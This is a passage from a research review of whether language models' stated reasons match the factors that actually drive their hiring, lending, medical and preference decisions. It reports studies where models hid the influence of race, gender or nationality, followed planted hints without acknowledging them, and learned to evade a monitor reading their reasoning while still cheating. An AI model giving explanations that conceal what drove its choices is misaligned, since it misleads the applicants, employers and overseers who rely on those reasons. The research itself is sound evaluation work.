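Matton's method scores every concept on a list, whether or not the model cites it. It therefore showed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cited race and gender when neither had affected its answer. The search by Arcuschin and colleagues would have discarded both concepts once the model cited them often enough. However, Matton's list contains the facts stated in a question, so it would probably omit an applicant's formal tone or grammatical mistakes.

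A model can also score high on Matton's measure when its explanations leave out something important. In one question, GPT-3.5 had to choose which of two office workers was productive, a wheelchair user typing on a laptop or a jogger writing in a notebook. It scored 0.84 because its explanations always cited what the workers were doing, which had the largest effect on its choice. The explanations never mentioned the wheelchair, although GPT-3.5 was less than a fifth as likely to choose the person with the laptop when that person was the jogger rather than the wheelchair user.

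The search can miss a factor whose effects cancel out, as the effects of chain ownership could in the hotel experiment. Arcuschin and colleagues used only one job, so they could not check whether a model favours women for some jobs and men for others. Repeating the search also gave different results. All five searches of Gemma 3 12B's loan decisions identified gender as a factor, but only two identified minority ethnicity, so a factor's absence from the table is weak evidence that it had no influence.

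The test left out some important factors. One was the age of job applicants, which was proposed but failed the quality check because making an applicant look older meant adding earlier jobs to the résumé, which also gave the applicant more experience. This is a significant gap in the hiring results because many countries prohibit employers from discriminating by age.

A model can also mention a factor and deny that it mattered. Grok 4.1 Fast discussed race far more openly than the other models. For one race-related factor in university admissions, it discussed race in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. It sometimes argued that an applicant's background "adds diversity value". In loan decisions, it noted applicants' demographics but called them "irrelevant to financial underwriting".

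The search counts such a denial as a mention, so it can discard a factor that did change the decision. That would leave out some of the most misleading explanations, since a false denial gives the reader more reason to rule a factor out than silence does. Matton's method should handle this better because it checks whether the explanation implies that a concept had an influence. A denied factor would count as uncited, and its effect would lower the score.

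The search can also miss a hidden bias when its grader mistakes related words for a mention of the factor. Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to apply a secret bias in each of 40 tests, and the search detected the bias in 34. It missed the other six because the grader wrongly concluded that the model had cited the factor.

Both methods usually change one factor at a time, which can leave other clues to that factor in place. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) gives the example of changing a loan applicant's race but not their postcode, which may still indicate race where neighbourhoods are segregated. Changing the stated race may then have little effect even if race matters to the decision.

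Taking names off résumés does not reliably hide an applicant's ethnicity or gender from a model. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 4,000 variants of 100 anonymised résumés for Singapore, covering four ethnicities and both genders. The languages an applicant spoke were enough to reveal ethnicity, and hobbies helped reveal gender. A model could therefore truthfully cite an applicant's languages while using them as a stand-in for ethnicity. Tan and colleagues also found that asking for an explanation may amplify the bias, so an employer who requests reasons as a safeguard could make the decisions less fair.

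### When the employer may not use the factor

An employer who doesn't know that gender affected a recommendation may break the law by following it. That is more serious than the slightly worse hotel a traveller may end up in when list order affects a recommendation without their knowledge.

Omitting a factor from the explanation is also more misleading here than in a hotel recommendation. If a model recommends a hotel without mentioning its place in the list, readers are unlikely to conclude that list order had no effect. But a fair comparison of two applicants would cite their skills and experience and leave out their gender, and a biased comparison that hid its bias would do the same. An employer may therefore take the omission of gender as a sign that the model followed the rules.

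An open admission that ethnicity affected a recommendation would be more useful to an employer than silence, even though it looks worse. If Grok 4.1 Fast writes that an applicant's ethnicity counts in his favour, an employer who is not allowed to consider ethnicity can disregard the recommendation. GPT-4.1 gives no such warning, although applicants' race shifted its university admissions decisions by 2.6 points. Training a model to stop mentioning race, without also removing its influence, would make the problem harder to detect.

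Having a person make the final decision may not help much. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with advice from a simulated AI that had racial preferences. They followed the advice up to 90% of the time, even when the bias was moderate. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) notes that some loan applicants in the European Union have a legal right to an explanation. That right does not help them discover a factor that the explanation omits.

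### Small averages and single applicants

An average effect of 3 points is almost no help in explaining why a model rejected a particular applicant. Suppose a model would interview 27% of applicants if their résumés showed a man and 30% if the same résumés showed a woman. Out of 1,000 résumés, it would reject 730 when they showed a man. Arcuschin and colleagues found that between 5% and 20% of pairs received different decisions. At 5%, the model would reject 40 of those 730 only when they showed a man, and it would reject 10 other résumés only when they showed a woman. At 20%, those figures would be 115 and 85.

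Between about 5% and 16% of the rejected men would therefore have got an interview if the model had seen the woman's version of their résumé. Some would have got one only because the model decided a second time and happened to answer differently. Gender explains the surplus of 30 men, but the results can't show which 30 they are.

That surplus still matters to an employer or a lender, who is responsible for all the decisions. Thirty people in every thousand would miss an interview for a reason the model never gives. The average also understates the effect on borderline applicants, since changing a name will rarely change the outcome of a very weak or very strong application. If only a fifth of the applications were close enough to go either way, an average effect of 3 percentage points would mean 15 points for that fifth.

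An employer can also investigate a single case by running two versions of an application many times, with one factor changed between them. The nursing example used 100 trials of each version, and swapping the candidates' genders changed the younger candidate's chance of being chosen by 44 percentage points. The employer has to know which factor to change, and a search like the one by Arcuschin and colleagues can suggest factors the employer would not have thought of, such as the tone of a letter.

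## Changing the stated reason to see whether the choice follows

When a model gives a reason for a recommendation, an experimenter can change the fact behind that reason in the input and ask again. If the model says it rejected a hotel for having no eco-certificate, she can add one to the hotel's card and see whether the model now picks it. This takes far fewer reruns than testing every factor, and it checks the reason the user read. But the results are harder to interpret than they seem, because almost any edit can change the choice.

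### Stated and inferred attributes

Freedman and Toni compared the attribute that a model named as decisive with the inferred attribute, the one that contributed most to the choice according to their regression. The model had to write the letter of its choice before the most important attribute, so naming the attribute could not influence the choice. The options were drugs, policies or software, each with four attributes. They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with more and with less reasoning. They fitted a separate regression for each model in each setting, so the weights describe that model's own choices.

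In another setting, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B chose between two plans to protect a hospital from cyberattacks. The plans differed in six attributes: threat reduction, speed of deployment, demands on staff, continuity of service, audit readiness and portability. Freedman and Toni fitted the regressions to 400 pairs of plans and tested them on another 100. They showed each pair in four arrangements and asked about each arrangement three times, which gives 1,200 test responses per model.

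| Model | Regression predicts the model's choice | Stated attribute matches the inferred one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84.7% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.0% | 56.0% |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because guessing would get half of the choices right but only a sixth of the attributes. A fairer baseline for the second column is a model that randomly names one of the attributes on which its chosen plan is ahead. If the plans' levels were drawn evenly and independently, this model would match the inferred attribute about 41% of the time (an illustrative calculation, not a figure from the paper). Both tested models did better. Qwen3-14B's choices were more predictable than the other model's, but its stated attributes were less accurate, so a model that chooses consistently doesn't necessarily describe its choices accurately.

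Some mismatches are unimportant because two attributes contributed almost equally. In the main settings, the stated attribute differed from the inferred one in 42.0% of cases in the quarter where the top two attributes were closest, but in only 11.0% in the quarter where one attribute led most clearly. When Freedman and Toni added a plainly irrelevant attribute to the drug choices, such as the packaging, the models named it in only 0.2% to 0.3% of cases.

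Asking the models in a separate prompt to score how decisive each attribute was, from 0 to 1, did not help. The highest-scoring attribute matched the inferred one 61.3% of the time in the main settings, compared with 61.0% for the attribute the models named directly.

### Removing each attribute in turn

To find out whether the regression or the model was wrong when they disagreed, Freedman and Toni took 314 such test cases and removed first one attribute and then the other. They also set the attribute to "medium" for both options, which makes it irrelevant to the comparison without leaving a gap in the text.

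| Change to the input | Choice changes when applied to the inferred attribute | Choice changes when applied to the stated attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the attribute | 186 of 314 (59.2%) | 113 of 314 (36.0%) |
| Set it to medium for both options | 187 of 314 (59.6%) | 96 of 314 (30.6%) |

The inferred attribute therefore influenced the choices more than the stated one did, at least in the three settings tested: GPT-5-mini choosing drugs, Qwen3-14B choosing policies and Ministral-3-14B choosing software, all with little or no reasoning.

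The stated attribute can be a real reason without being the main one. In the earlier example, drug A is ahead on efficacy and safety, which add 1.6 and 1.0 to its log-odds. Suppose it is behind on adherence and durability, which subtract 0.8 and 0.6. The total is 1.2, so the model picks A about 77% of the time. If the model cites safety and an experimenter removes it, the total falls to 0.2 and the model still picks A 55% of the time. Removing efficacy instead lowers the total to −0.4 and A's share to 40%. Safety helped A too, but only removing efficacy makes B the more likely choice. If A were further behind on durability, at −1.2, the original total would be 0.6 and removing either attribute would make B more likely.

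Some of the 36.0% is probably noise. With no attribute changed, two responses from a model to the same problem disagreed on the choice about 27% of the time across different arrangements and repeats. Simple repeats would probably disagree less often, since in the hospital setting GPT-5-mini's responses disagreed about 18% of the time across arrangements and repeats, but neutralising its least influential attribute changed only 9.3% of its choices. But the 314 cases are likely to include many close calls, where repeats disagree more. The finding that the inferred attribute has the larger effect is fairly secure, because noise affects both removals, but the stated attribute's own effect could be much smaller than 36%.

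The stated attributes also changed more often than the choices. In the hospital setting, neutralising one attribute changed GPT-5-mini's choice in 9.3% to 23.8% of cases, depending on the attribute, and changed the attribute it named in 16.9% to 43.0%.

### Supplying what a rejected option lacked

Models also give reasons for rejecting an option, such as "this film's profile names no director". Researchers can check the profile and, if the fact is missing, add it. Rastogi (2026) did this with quiz questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, such as which of several films had the director who died first. Each option came with a short profile, and the model had to choose an option and explain why it had rejected another.

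About 32% of the specific complaints named a gap that was not there. A false complaint can still be faithful, since the model may have misread the profile and rejected the option for that reason. But it is the easiest kind of bad reason to catch, because the user only has to check it against the profile.

Where the rejected rival's profile lacked the fact, Rastogi added a real sentence stating it and asked the question afresh at temperature 0. The control was an irrelevant sentence of the same length, added to the same profile. Rastogi also tried both sentences in the profile of a third option that the model had not mentioned.

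In the first run, which used three open models, the missing fact changed the choice more often than the irrelevant sentence did. Out of about 380 cases, only the missing fact changed the choice in 25, and only the irrelevant sentence did in 7. Dividing 25 by 7 gives an odds ratio of 3.57, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.54 to 8.26. The result remained significant after a correction for the study's twelve comparisons. The net difference was small, at 18 cases, or just under 5% of the total.

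The effect did not replicate on three other models, where the two counts were 10 and 6. All three belong to or derive from the Qwen family, so they are not a broad sample. The cases were also too few to rule out an effect as large as the first.

### An irrelevant sentence in the right place

Rastogi's strongest result, which is unrelated to the missing fact, comes from a third run with six options instead of four. The same irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when it was in the named rival's profile than when it was in the third option's. In 36 cases the choice changed only when the sentence was in the rival's profile, and in 9 cases only when it was in the third option's.

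One possible explanation is that the rival was already close to winning. Before any edit, the models gave it about twice the probability of the third option, so a smaller disturbance might be enough to change the result. Rastogi could not confirm this. When the experiment measured changes in the options' probabilities instead of the final choice, the irrelevant sentence affected the rival less than the third option. None of the three explanations Rastogi tested accounted for the disagreement between the two measures.

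If a model really prefers films whose profiles name a director, adding a director should also help a film it never mentioned. Rastogi designed the experiment mainly to test this. In the first run, adding the missing fact to the third option helped it more than adding an irrelevant sentence in 17 cases and less in 6, a difference that was not significant after the correction. In the third run, the split was 22 to 5, which was significant, but only because of one model, Mistral-7B.

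The two sentences also differed in more than relevance. The sentence with the missing fact mentioned another of the options 28.0% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the irrelevant one, but the effects did not shrink when Rastogi looked only at cases where neither sentence mentioned another option. How naturally each sentence fitted its profile mattered more. In the third of cases where the two sentences were closest in how naturally they fitted, the first run's odds ratio fell from 3.57 to 2.00 and was no longer significant.

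A model may also change its answer for a good reason. If the question is which director died first, a newly added date of death is evidence about the answer. The model should use that date whether or not the missing date was the reason for the earlier rejection.

### Small models and their own edits

The models Rastogi tested include Llama 8B and Mistral 7B, which are small by current standards, and the task has right answers, unlike most recommendations. Larger models may give better reasons. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters. Each model classified a text, such as a film review, tried to edit it as little as possible to reverse its own classification, and then classified the new version. The share of edits that reversed the classification rose by about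 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

That increase is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it appears. A model can turn a positive review into a negative one by using common features of negative reviews, even if it can't identify why it classified the original as positive. There is also no baseline for how often an irrelevant edit would change the classification.

When Kalyvas and colleagues made the models first state the key evidence for their classification and then edit it, the models' explanations became more plausible but less faithful. The edits more closely matched the evidence that people had marked, but they reversed the classification less often.

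### Removing the evidence behind a medical answer

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested three closed models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, on 100 multiple-choice questions from a medical exam. For each answer, the model gave up to five reasoning steps, each quoting the words in the question that supported it. The researchers then replaced one quoted passage at a time in the question with a redaction marker and asked again. They describe this as removing a reasoning step, but it removes evidence from the question.

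| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Removals that changed the answer | Removals that made a right answer wrong | Removals that made a wrong answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 90% | 10% | 5% | 31% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 78% | 12% | 11% | 14% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 89% | 84% | 11% | 9% | 22% |

Afolabi and colleagues conclude from the last two columns that removing a step helped more often than it hurt, which suggests that the steps were often not the real reasons. But the two columns cover very different numbers of questions. ChatGPT-5 answered 92 questions correctly and 8 incorrectly. Losing 5% of 92 removes about 4.6 correct answers, while gaining 31% of 8 adds about 2.5, so its accuracy fell. (The paper's text gives Claude's drop as 1 point, but its table gives 8, and only 8 fits the other figures.) Models are also likely to be less sure of the answers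 they get wrong, so those answers may change more easily whatever the reason. The published results don't include reruns with nothing changed, which would show how often answers change anyway.

The low share of removals that changed the answer is not strong evidence against the stated reasons either. One question describes a baby boy with light-colored skin, silver hair and "recurrent bacterial infections", and the model quotes those last three words in one of its steps. With those words removed, the next sentence of the question still says that he has been in hospital several times because of bacterial infections. The model could therefore have relied completely on the infections and still given the same answer. Even removing every mention of them might not change the answer, because exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. As with the client whose age and goal each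 pointed to the same adviser, the test measures only whether one piece of evidence was necessary.

### Moving the options and inserting hints

In their second test, Afolabi and colleagues showed each model three solved examples in which the right answer was always option B, then asked a new question. When the right answer was a different option, the models picked B only 1% to 2% of the time. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues had found that the same kind of cue misled GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. The newer models may be more robust, or the medical questions may have been too easy for the cue to matter. None of the explanations mentioned position, which was accurate because position had almost no effect.

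When a question ended with a hint stating that a particular wrong option was correct, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell to between 13% and 26%. A keyword search found no acknowledgment of the hint in the explanations from ChatGPT-5 and Gemini Pro 2.5, though it may have missed subtle wording. Claude 4.1 Opus acknowledged the hint in 51 of 100 responses. It followed the hint in 41 of those 51 and in 39 of the other 49, so it followed the hint about equally often whether or not it acknowledged it. When the hint was correct, Claude never acknowledged it, although such hints changed 11% of its answers.

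Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, also found that smaller models rarely acknowledged what had influenced their answers when they explained them afterwards. A sentence reporting that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option made three models choose that option more often, by 64 to 68 percentage points. Three of the four models tested gave the expert's view as a reason in at most 1.8% of their explanations, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

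### What the designs establish about one reason

Testing two attributes against each other gives the clearest evidence that a stated reason was not the main one, because it compares the stated reason with its strongest competitor on the same choice. This test is also the hardest to use on a real recommendation, because the regression needs hundreds of similar choices in which every option has the same few attributes.

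Testing a stated reason by supplying a missing fact or redacting a quotation requires only one recommendation, but neither edit identifies a stronger reason that the model left out. A hint experiment can reveal an omission, but only of a cue that the experimenter planted.

These designs show how the model responds to a new input, but none fully establishes that the stated reason caused the original choice. Rastogi notes that the model makes a new decision each time the question is repeated. People also justify choices they never made. In an experiment Rastogi cites, researchers handed participants a photograph of a face they had not chosen. At most 26% noticed, and the rest explained why they had preferred it.

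### Controls for a convincing test

The first control is to rerun the original input several times. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collect 30 responses to each version of a prompt. They count an edit as effective if it changes how often a behaviour occurs by at least 50 percentage points and as ineffective if the change is 15 points or less, and they exclude anything in between. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming two variables reduced this to 1 of 30. Smaller effects can be real too, but detecting them takes more reruns.

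Another control, like Yang and colleagues' paraphrases, is an edit that resembles the real one but leaves out the factor in question. Eftekharizadeh argues that only the difference between the two edits' effects counts as evidence, and that a failed control leaves the factor's influence "not established" rather than ruling it out. The control has to match the real edit closely. Eftekharizadeh altered a pattern inside one model that seemed to represent the expert's choice, and the explanations shifted far more than after a random alteration of similar form. But altering a pattern fitted in the same way to scrambled data produced 61% to 76% of that effect, so most of it did not depend on which option the expert had chosen.

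The experimenter should also read the edited text to check that a deleted fact does not survive in another sentence, that an added one does not contradict the rest, and that nothing else relevant has changed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* warns that random insertions and unrestricted rewrites by a language model often produce irrelevant or unrealistic inputs. The experimenter should also check the program that records the choices. The first version of Rastogi's program recorded a rejected option as the chosen one in 17.1% of the responses that could be checked. With that error, the study would have reported six significant results instead of four.

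Suppose a model tells Ruth, the client from the adviser example, that it passed over Adviser 4 because his record doesn't mention retirement income. An experimenter adds a sentence to his record, and in separate reruns to the record of Adviser 9, whom the model did not mention. She runs each version 50 times and counts how often the model recommends the adviser whose record she edited:

| Sentence added | Adviser 4 | Adviser 9 |
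|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 |
| An irrelevant sentence of the same length | 9 | 2 |
| Experience with retirement income | 23 | 8 |

The sentence about retirement income raises Adviser 4's count by 19, but the irrelevant sentence raises it by 5, so only the remaining 14 are evidence that retirement income mattered. The corresponding figure for Adviser 9 is 6, which suggests that the model values this experience in other advisers too, although a difference that small could be partly chance. If the irrelevant sentence had raised Adviser 4's count to 20, this test would have given almost no support to the stated reason.

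This test could still miss a more important reason. The model might have passed over Adviser 4 mainly because he usually works with younger clients, and the sentence about retirement income might have outweighed that. To find out, the experimenter would have to change the generation of clients listed in his record, run a matched control for that change, and compare its effect with that of the sentence about retirement income.

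## Models trained to follow known preferences

Freedman and Toni had to infer from a regression which attribute decided each choice. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by setting the model's preferences themselves. They choose a weight for each attribute, train the model on choices that follow those weights, and then ask it which weights it uses. If they draw the weights at random, the model can't report them correctly just by describing what people usually care about.

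### Weights the model never sees

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They created 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for instance, chooses between condos and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differ on the same five attributes, and each attribute has a random weight from −100 to 100 for that character. Macbeth was therefore as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The character picks the option with the higher score:

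score = Σ weight × (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

Suppose Macbeth's weight is 80 for walkability and −100 for ceiling height. Condo A is at the top of the range for walkability and condo B is halfway, which puts A ahead by 40 points. A's ceilings are higher by 30% of the range, which reduces its lead by 30 points. If the condos are equal on everything else, A scores 10 points higher, so Macbeth chooses it. The training data contain the two condos and the choice of A, but never the weights. Each model learned from 50 such choices per character.

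Plunkett and colleagues then had the models make 50 new choices for each character and used logistic regression to estimate the weights the models had learned. They could check these estimates against the weights they had installed. The correlation was 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

To get the reports, they showed the models more pairs of options in separate conversations and asked how heavily they weighted each attribute, from −100 to 100. The models did not state a choice, so they had no choices to look back at. One character's results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

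| Attribute of the condo | Installed weight | Learned weight | Reported weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walkability | 80 | 90 | 30 |
| Ceiling height | −100 | −80 | −20 |
| Floor area | 35 | 60 | 60 |
| Quiet surroundings | −65 | −40 | 55 |
| Natural light | −10 | 30 | 70 |

The learned and reported weights in this example correlate at 0.54, the same as GPT-4o's result across all the characters. GPT-4o-mini's result was 0.50. A report with this correlation can still be badly misleading. If the model in the example listed its three most important reasons, it would give natural light, floor area and quiet surroundings, and leave out the two attributes that influenced its choices most. It would also report a preference for quiet when its choices favoured noise.

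The trained models' reports contained information about the training. When Plunkett and colleagues put the same questions to the original models, which had not learned the new preferences, those models' answers had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the learned weights. Some of the trained models' errors may come from the regression, because 50 choices give only a rough estimate of five weights. But even if that explained the whole difference between the installed and learned weights, correcting for it would raise GPT-4o's correlation only from 0.54 to about 0.64 (0.54 divided by 0.84).

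### Training on accurate reports

Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models to report their weights, using the installed weights of 50 characters as the right answers. They tested the models on the other 50 characters, then swapped the two halves and averaged the results. The correlation between reported and learned weights rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini.

The gain extended to preferences the models had not been trained to have. The models made choices for 100 new characters, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer, using only what they already assumed about each character. Training on the original characters' weights raised the correlation for the new characters from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

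Part of this gain may come from models learning to use the answer scale correctly. Models had to report how "heavily" they weighted each attribute, on a scale that includes negative numbers. A model that strongly prefers low prices might answer 80, meaning that price matters a lot, when the scale requires −80. Training on correct reports would correct this mistake and raise the correlation, even if the model learned nothing new about its preferences. Comparing the sizes of the weights without their signs would show how much of the gain came from this. The test also covered only choices between two options with five numerical attributes, so it does not show that the training would help a model explain a medical diagnosis or a match with a financial adviser.

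Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models examined their own decision process. Training a model to choose like Macbeth may also teach it to describe Macbeth's preferences correctly. The description would then be accurate without coming from the process that makes the choices.

### When accurate reports appear

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked inside the models for evidence on this point. They repeated the training with Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, and found that a model can learn to follow preferences long before it can report them. After 1,000 training steps, the choices of the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, correlated with the installed weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the training included no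 reports.

The smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well as the largest one, but their reports never became accurate. At 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reports tended to contradict the choices. The largest model's result is also a favourable case, because Atkinson and colleagues selected its training settings from 15 random combinations, partly for the accuracy of the reports. The result therefore shows that accurate reports can develop without training on reports, but not how often they do.

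How accurately a model reports its preferences seems to depend on where it stores them. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and the version with accurate reports stored its preferences five or six layers earlier than the version without. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the parts of the model that put information into words can only use preferences stored early enough. They tested this on a 14-billion-parameter model with 40 layers, which reported its preferences badly after ordinary training. When they trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much more accurate.

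Atkinson and colleagues also trained 32 pairs of models on new characters. Both models in a pair learned from the same data, but one started from the 1,000-step version and the other from the 3,000-step version. The researchers scored how much each model used the same newly trained parameters for choosing and for reporting, with 1 meaning identical use. The models with accurate reports averaged 0.34 and the others 0.08. This suggests that accurate reports come partly from the same source as the choices. The two groups' scores overlap, so a low score does not show that a particular model's reports are wrong.

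### A loan officer with a hidden rule

In the experiments above, researchers asked the models directly how much weight they gave each factor. *Do models say what they learn?* (2025), an online write-up of preliminary research, examines whether a model mentions a new preference in its reasoning trace without being asked about it. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small chat model, to write its reasoning and then approve or reject applications for a $5,000 loan. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and the training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Most of the reward was for approving Canadians and rejecting Americans, and the rest was for using the right format, so the content of the reasoning did not affect the reward.

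The model learned the rule after about 150 training steps and followed it in about 99.5% of 2,000 new applications. Nationality never appeared as a factor in its reasoning. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of responses, barely more than the 42.8% before training, and usually only in a summary of the application.

The reasoning did change in other ways. One pair of loan applications differed only in the applicant's nationality. Both described a 65-year-old man who spent $1,090 a year more than he earned. When he was Canadian, the model called the deficit a minor concern and the loan small compared with his income, and it approved the loan. When he was American, it treated the deficit as a sign of financial strain, called the loan a significant portion of his income, and rejected it.

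The researchers tested whether the reasoning affected the recommendation, using 1,200 responses that did not mention nationality. They switched the applicant's nationality, kept some or all of the original reasoning, and had the model finish the response again.

| Original reasoning kept | Recommendations that stayed the same |
|---|---|
| All of it, with no more reasoning allowed | about 85% |
| All of it, with more reasoning allowed | 75% |
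| Only the first half, with the model writing the rest | about 37% |

The 85% is weaker evidence than it looks that the model based its recommendation on its reasoning. As one commenter on the post pointed out, the reasoning seems to end by stating whether the applicant is likely to repay, so the model only had to turn that sentence into "approve" or "reject". The last row is more informative because cutting the second half of the reasoning removes that conclusion. If the remaining half had no influence, almost every recommendation would have switched to match the new nationality. More than a third did not, so the model's early remarks about income and employment already favoured one answer.

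Another commenter expected that with longer training the model would rely less on its reasoning, since nationality alone is enough to get every answer right. The researchers did not test this.

The researchers repeated the training with other rules, based on gender, age, education, occupation or net income. The model rarely cited the attribute it had learned to use, even when it was one that a lender could reasonably consider, such as occupation. Net income was an exception, but the model could cite it and still misrepresent its role. In one version, the model was rewarded for approving people who spent more than they earned. It rejected an applicant with a surplus of $90 because the surplus was too small to support more debt, and described another applicant's deficit of $940 as not significant. GPT-4o mini, which graded the reasoning, counted such responses as citing net income, even though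 they concealed that a deficit counted in the applicant's favour.

### Why reasons and influences diverge

There are at least four possible explanations for the gap between stated reasons and measured influence, and more than one may be right.

A model may simply write what usually counts as a good reason. This fits the adviser experiment, where different models' stated reasons agreed with one another more closely than with the models' own behaviour. It can also explain why stated reasons are often correct. Atkinson and colleagues found that, before any training on preferences, all but the smallest Qwen3 model reported their weights better than chance. They suggest that common sense guided both the choices and the reports. But common sense can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o's reports correlated at 0.54 with the random weights it had learned, which common sense couldn't predict.

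A model may also have limited access to what drives its choices. The best evidence is the Qwen3 model that, after 1,000 training steps, chose well but could not yet report its preferences. Concealment is an unlikely explanation, because nobody had rewarded or penalised its reports and it had no obvious reason to hide a character's taste in washing machines. The loan experiment is weaker evidence of limited access, because the researchers read the model's reasoning but did not ask it which attribute it relied on. It might have named nationality if they had.

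A more worrying possibility is that training rewards models for giving acceptable explanations. This would explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o almost never cited people's identity in Matton's experiment, whether or not identity had influenced their answers. *Do models say what they learn?* cites an experiment in which a model trained against a monitor that read its reasoning could learn to keep cheating without writing about it. The loan training put no such pressure on the model's reasoning, but the model's earlier training as a chatbot may have discouraged it from citing nationality.

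However, models also leave out factors nobody would object to, such as an applicant's occupation or the number of reviews a hotel has. In Young's experiment with planted hints, models acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key more than twice as often as a claim about their own earlier answer. If models mainly omitted what sounds bad, we would expect them to acknowledge the stolen key less often.

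Finally, mentioning a factor may not help the model reach its answer. The loan model could go straight from "Canadian" to approval, so writing the rule down would not have increased its reward. The researchers found some support for this explanation. After training, the model usually cited an attribute more often if citing it had been correlated with correct answers before training, and less often if it had been correlated with wrong ones, though these changes were small. The researchers also note that models which learn complicated ways to cheat on programming tasks typically describe them in their reasoning, perhaps because they need to work out the steps.

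If this were the main problem, asking a model directly about each factor should solve it. But in Freedman and Toni's experiment, models were no more accurate when they scored every attribute in a separate prompt than when they named just one. This explanation also can't account for why a model that has already chosen, as in the hotel experiment, still cites some factors far more than others.

For ordinary recommendations, the first two explanations fit the evidence best. The model often can't report what influenced it, so it gives familiar reasons instead. Pressure to sound acceptable probably matters more when race, gender or nationality is involved.

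### Do people do better?

People's stated reasons also only partly match their choices. Plunkett and colleagues cite 0.80 as the highest correlation found between the weights people report and the weights that guide their choices. The two GPT-4o models scored well below that before they were trained on reports (0.50 and 0.54), but only slightly below it afterwards (0.74 and 0.75). Because 0.80 is the best human result, it does not show that a typical person is more accurate than a model.

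Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, trace research on this question in people back to at least 1971. They give three possible causes of a mismatch between stated and actual reasons: people may lack insight into their judgements, they may judge inconsistently, or the researcher may measure something different from what they meant. All three can affect tests of language models too. They also describe a well-known argument from 1977 that people explain their judgements with theories about what ought to matter, so their explanations are right only when those theories are. This argument closely resembles the idea that models write what usually counts as a good reason.

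Chen and colleagues' own evidence comes from 1,396 people who said how much they valued seven qualities in a chatbot's responses, such as factual accuracy and creativity. These people then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. Features the survey had not asked about, including length, formatting and refusals, were at least as closely related to the ratings as text measures designed to match the seven qualities.

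The mismatch was partly due to how the qualities were measured. People who said they valued a quality favoured models that other participants perceived as having it, but did not give higher ratings to responses that scored well on the text measure for it. Specific comments were more informative than general priorities. People who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, but participants' priorities among the seven qualities did not predict how much weight they gave length.

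Participants' priorities also changed between the survey and their choices. Before using the chatbots, they rated creativity at 69.8 out of 100 and reflecting their values at 54.2. When they explained why they had chosen a response, they rated values higher than creativity, at 67.0 and 62.1.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two invented patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependants. People who completed all five sessions then rated how much each feature had influenced them, and the researchers compared these ratings with estimates based on the participants' choices.

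The scores were least accurate for the people who answered repeated questions most consistently. Keswani and colleagues think these people based their decisions on very few features but reported others as relevant too. The difference between groups was only borderline significant, and it did not appear when people ranked the features instead of scoring them. Still, the pattern resembles Freedman and Toni's hospital result, where the model with the more predictable choices gave the less accurate reasons.

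## Predicting a model's next answer from its explanation

Someone who reads a model's reasons often wants to know what the model would do in a slightly different case. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (February 2026), Mayne, Kang and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar cases, and they test whether explanations do this. Their results are the best evidence so far that stated reasons contain information about how models decide.

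They also wanted a test that would keep working as models improve. Tests with planted cues work only when the cue changes the model's answer, which happens less often with newer models. According to Mayne and colleagues, Anthropic dropped its version of the cue test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some cues still work, though, as Afolabi and colleagues found with hints in medical questions.

### How the test works

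The tested model reads a short profile and answers a two-choice question about it, such as whether an employee is likely to leave the company soon. It also writes an explanation and lists the most important factors, as many as it finds relevant. Another model, the predictor, receives the profile, the answer and a comparison profile that differs in one or two features. It predicts the tested model's answer for the comparison profile, once without the explanation and once with it.

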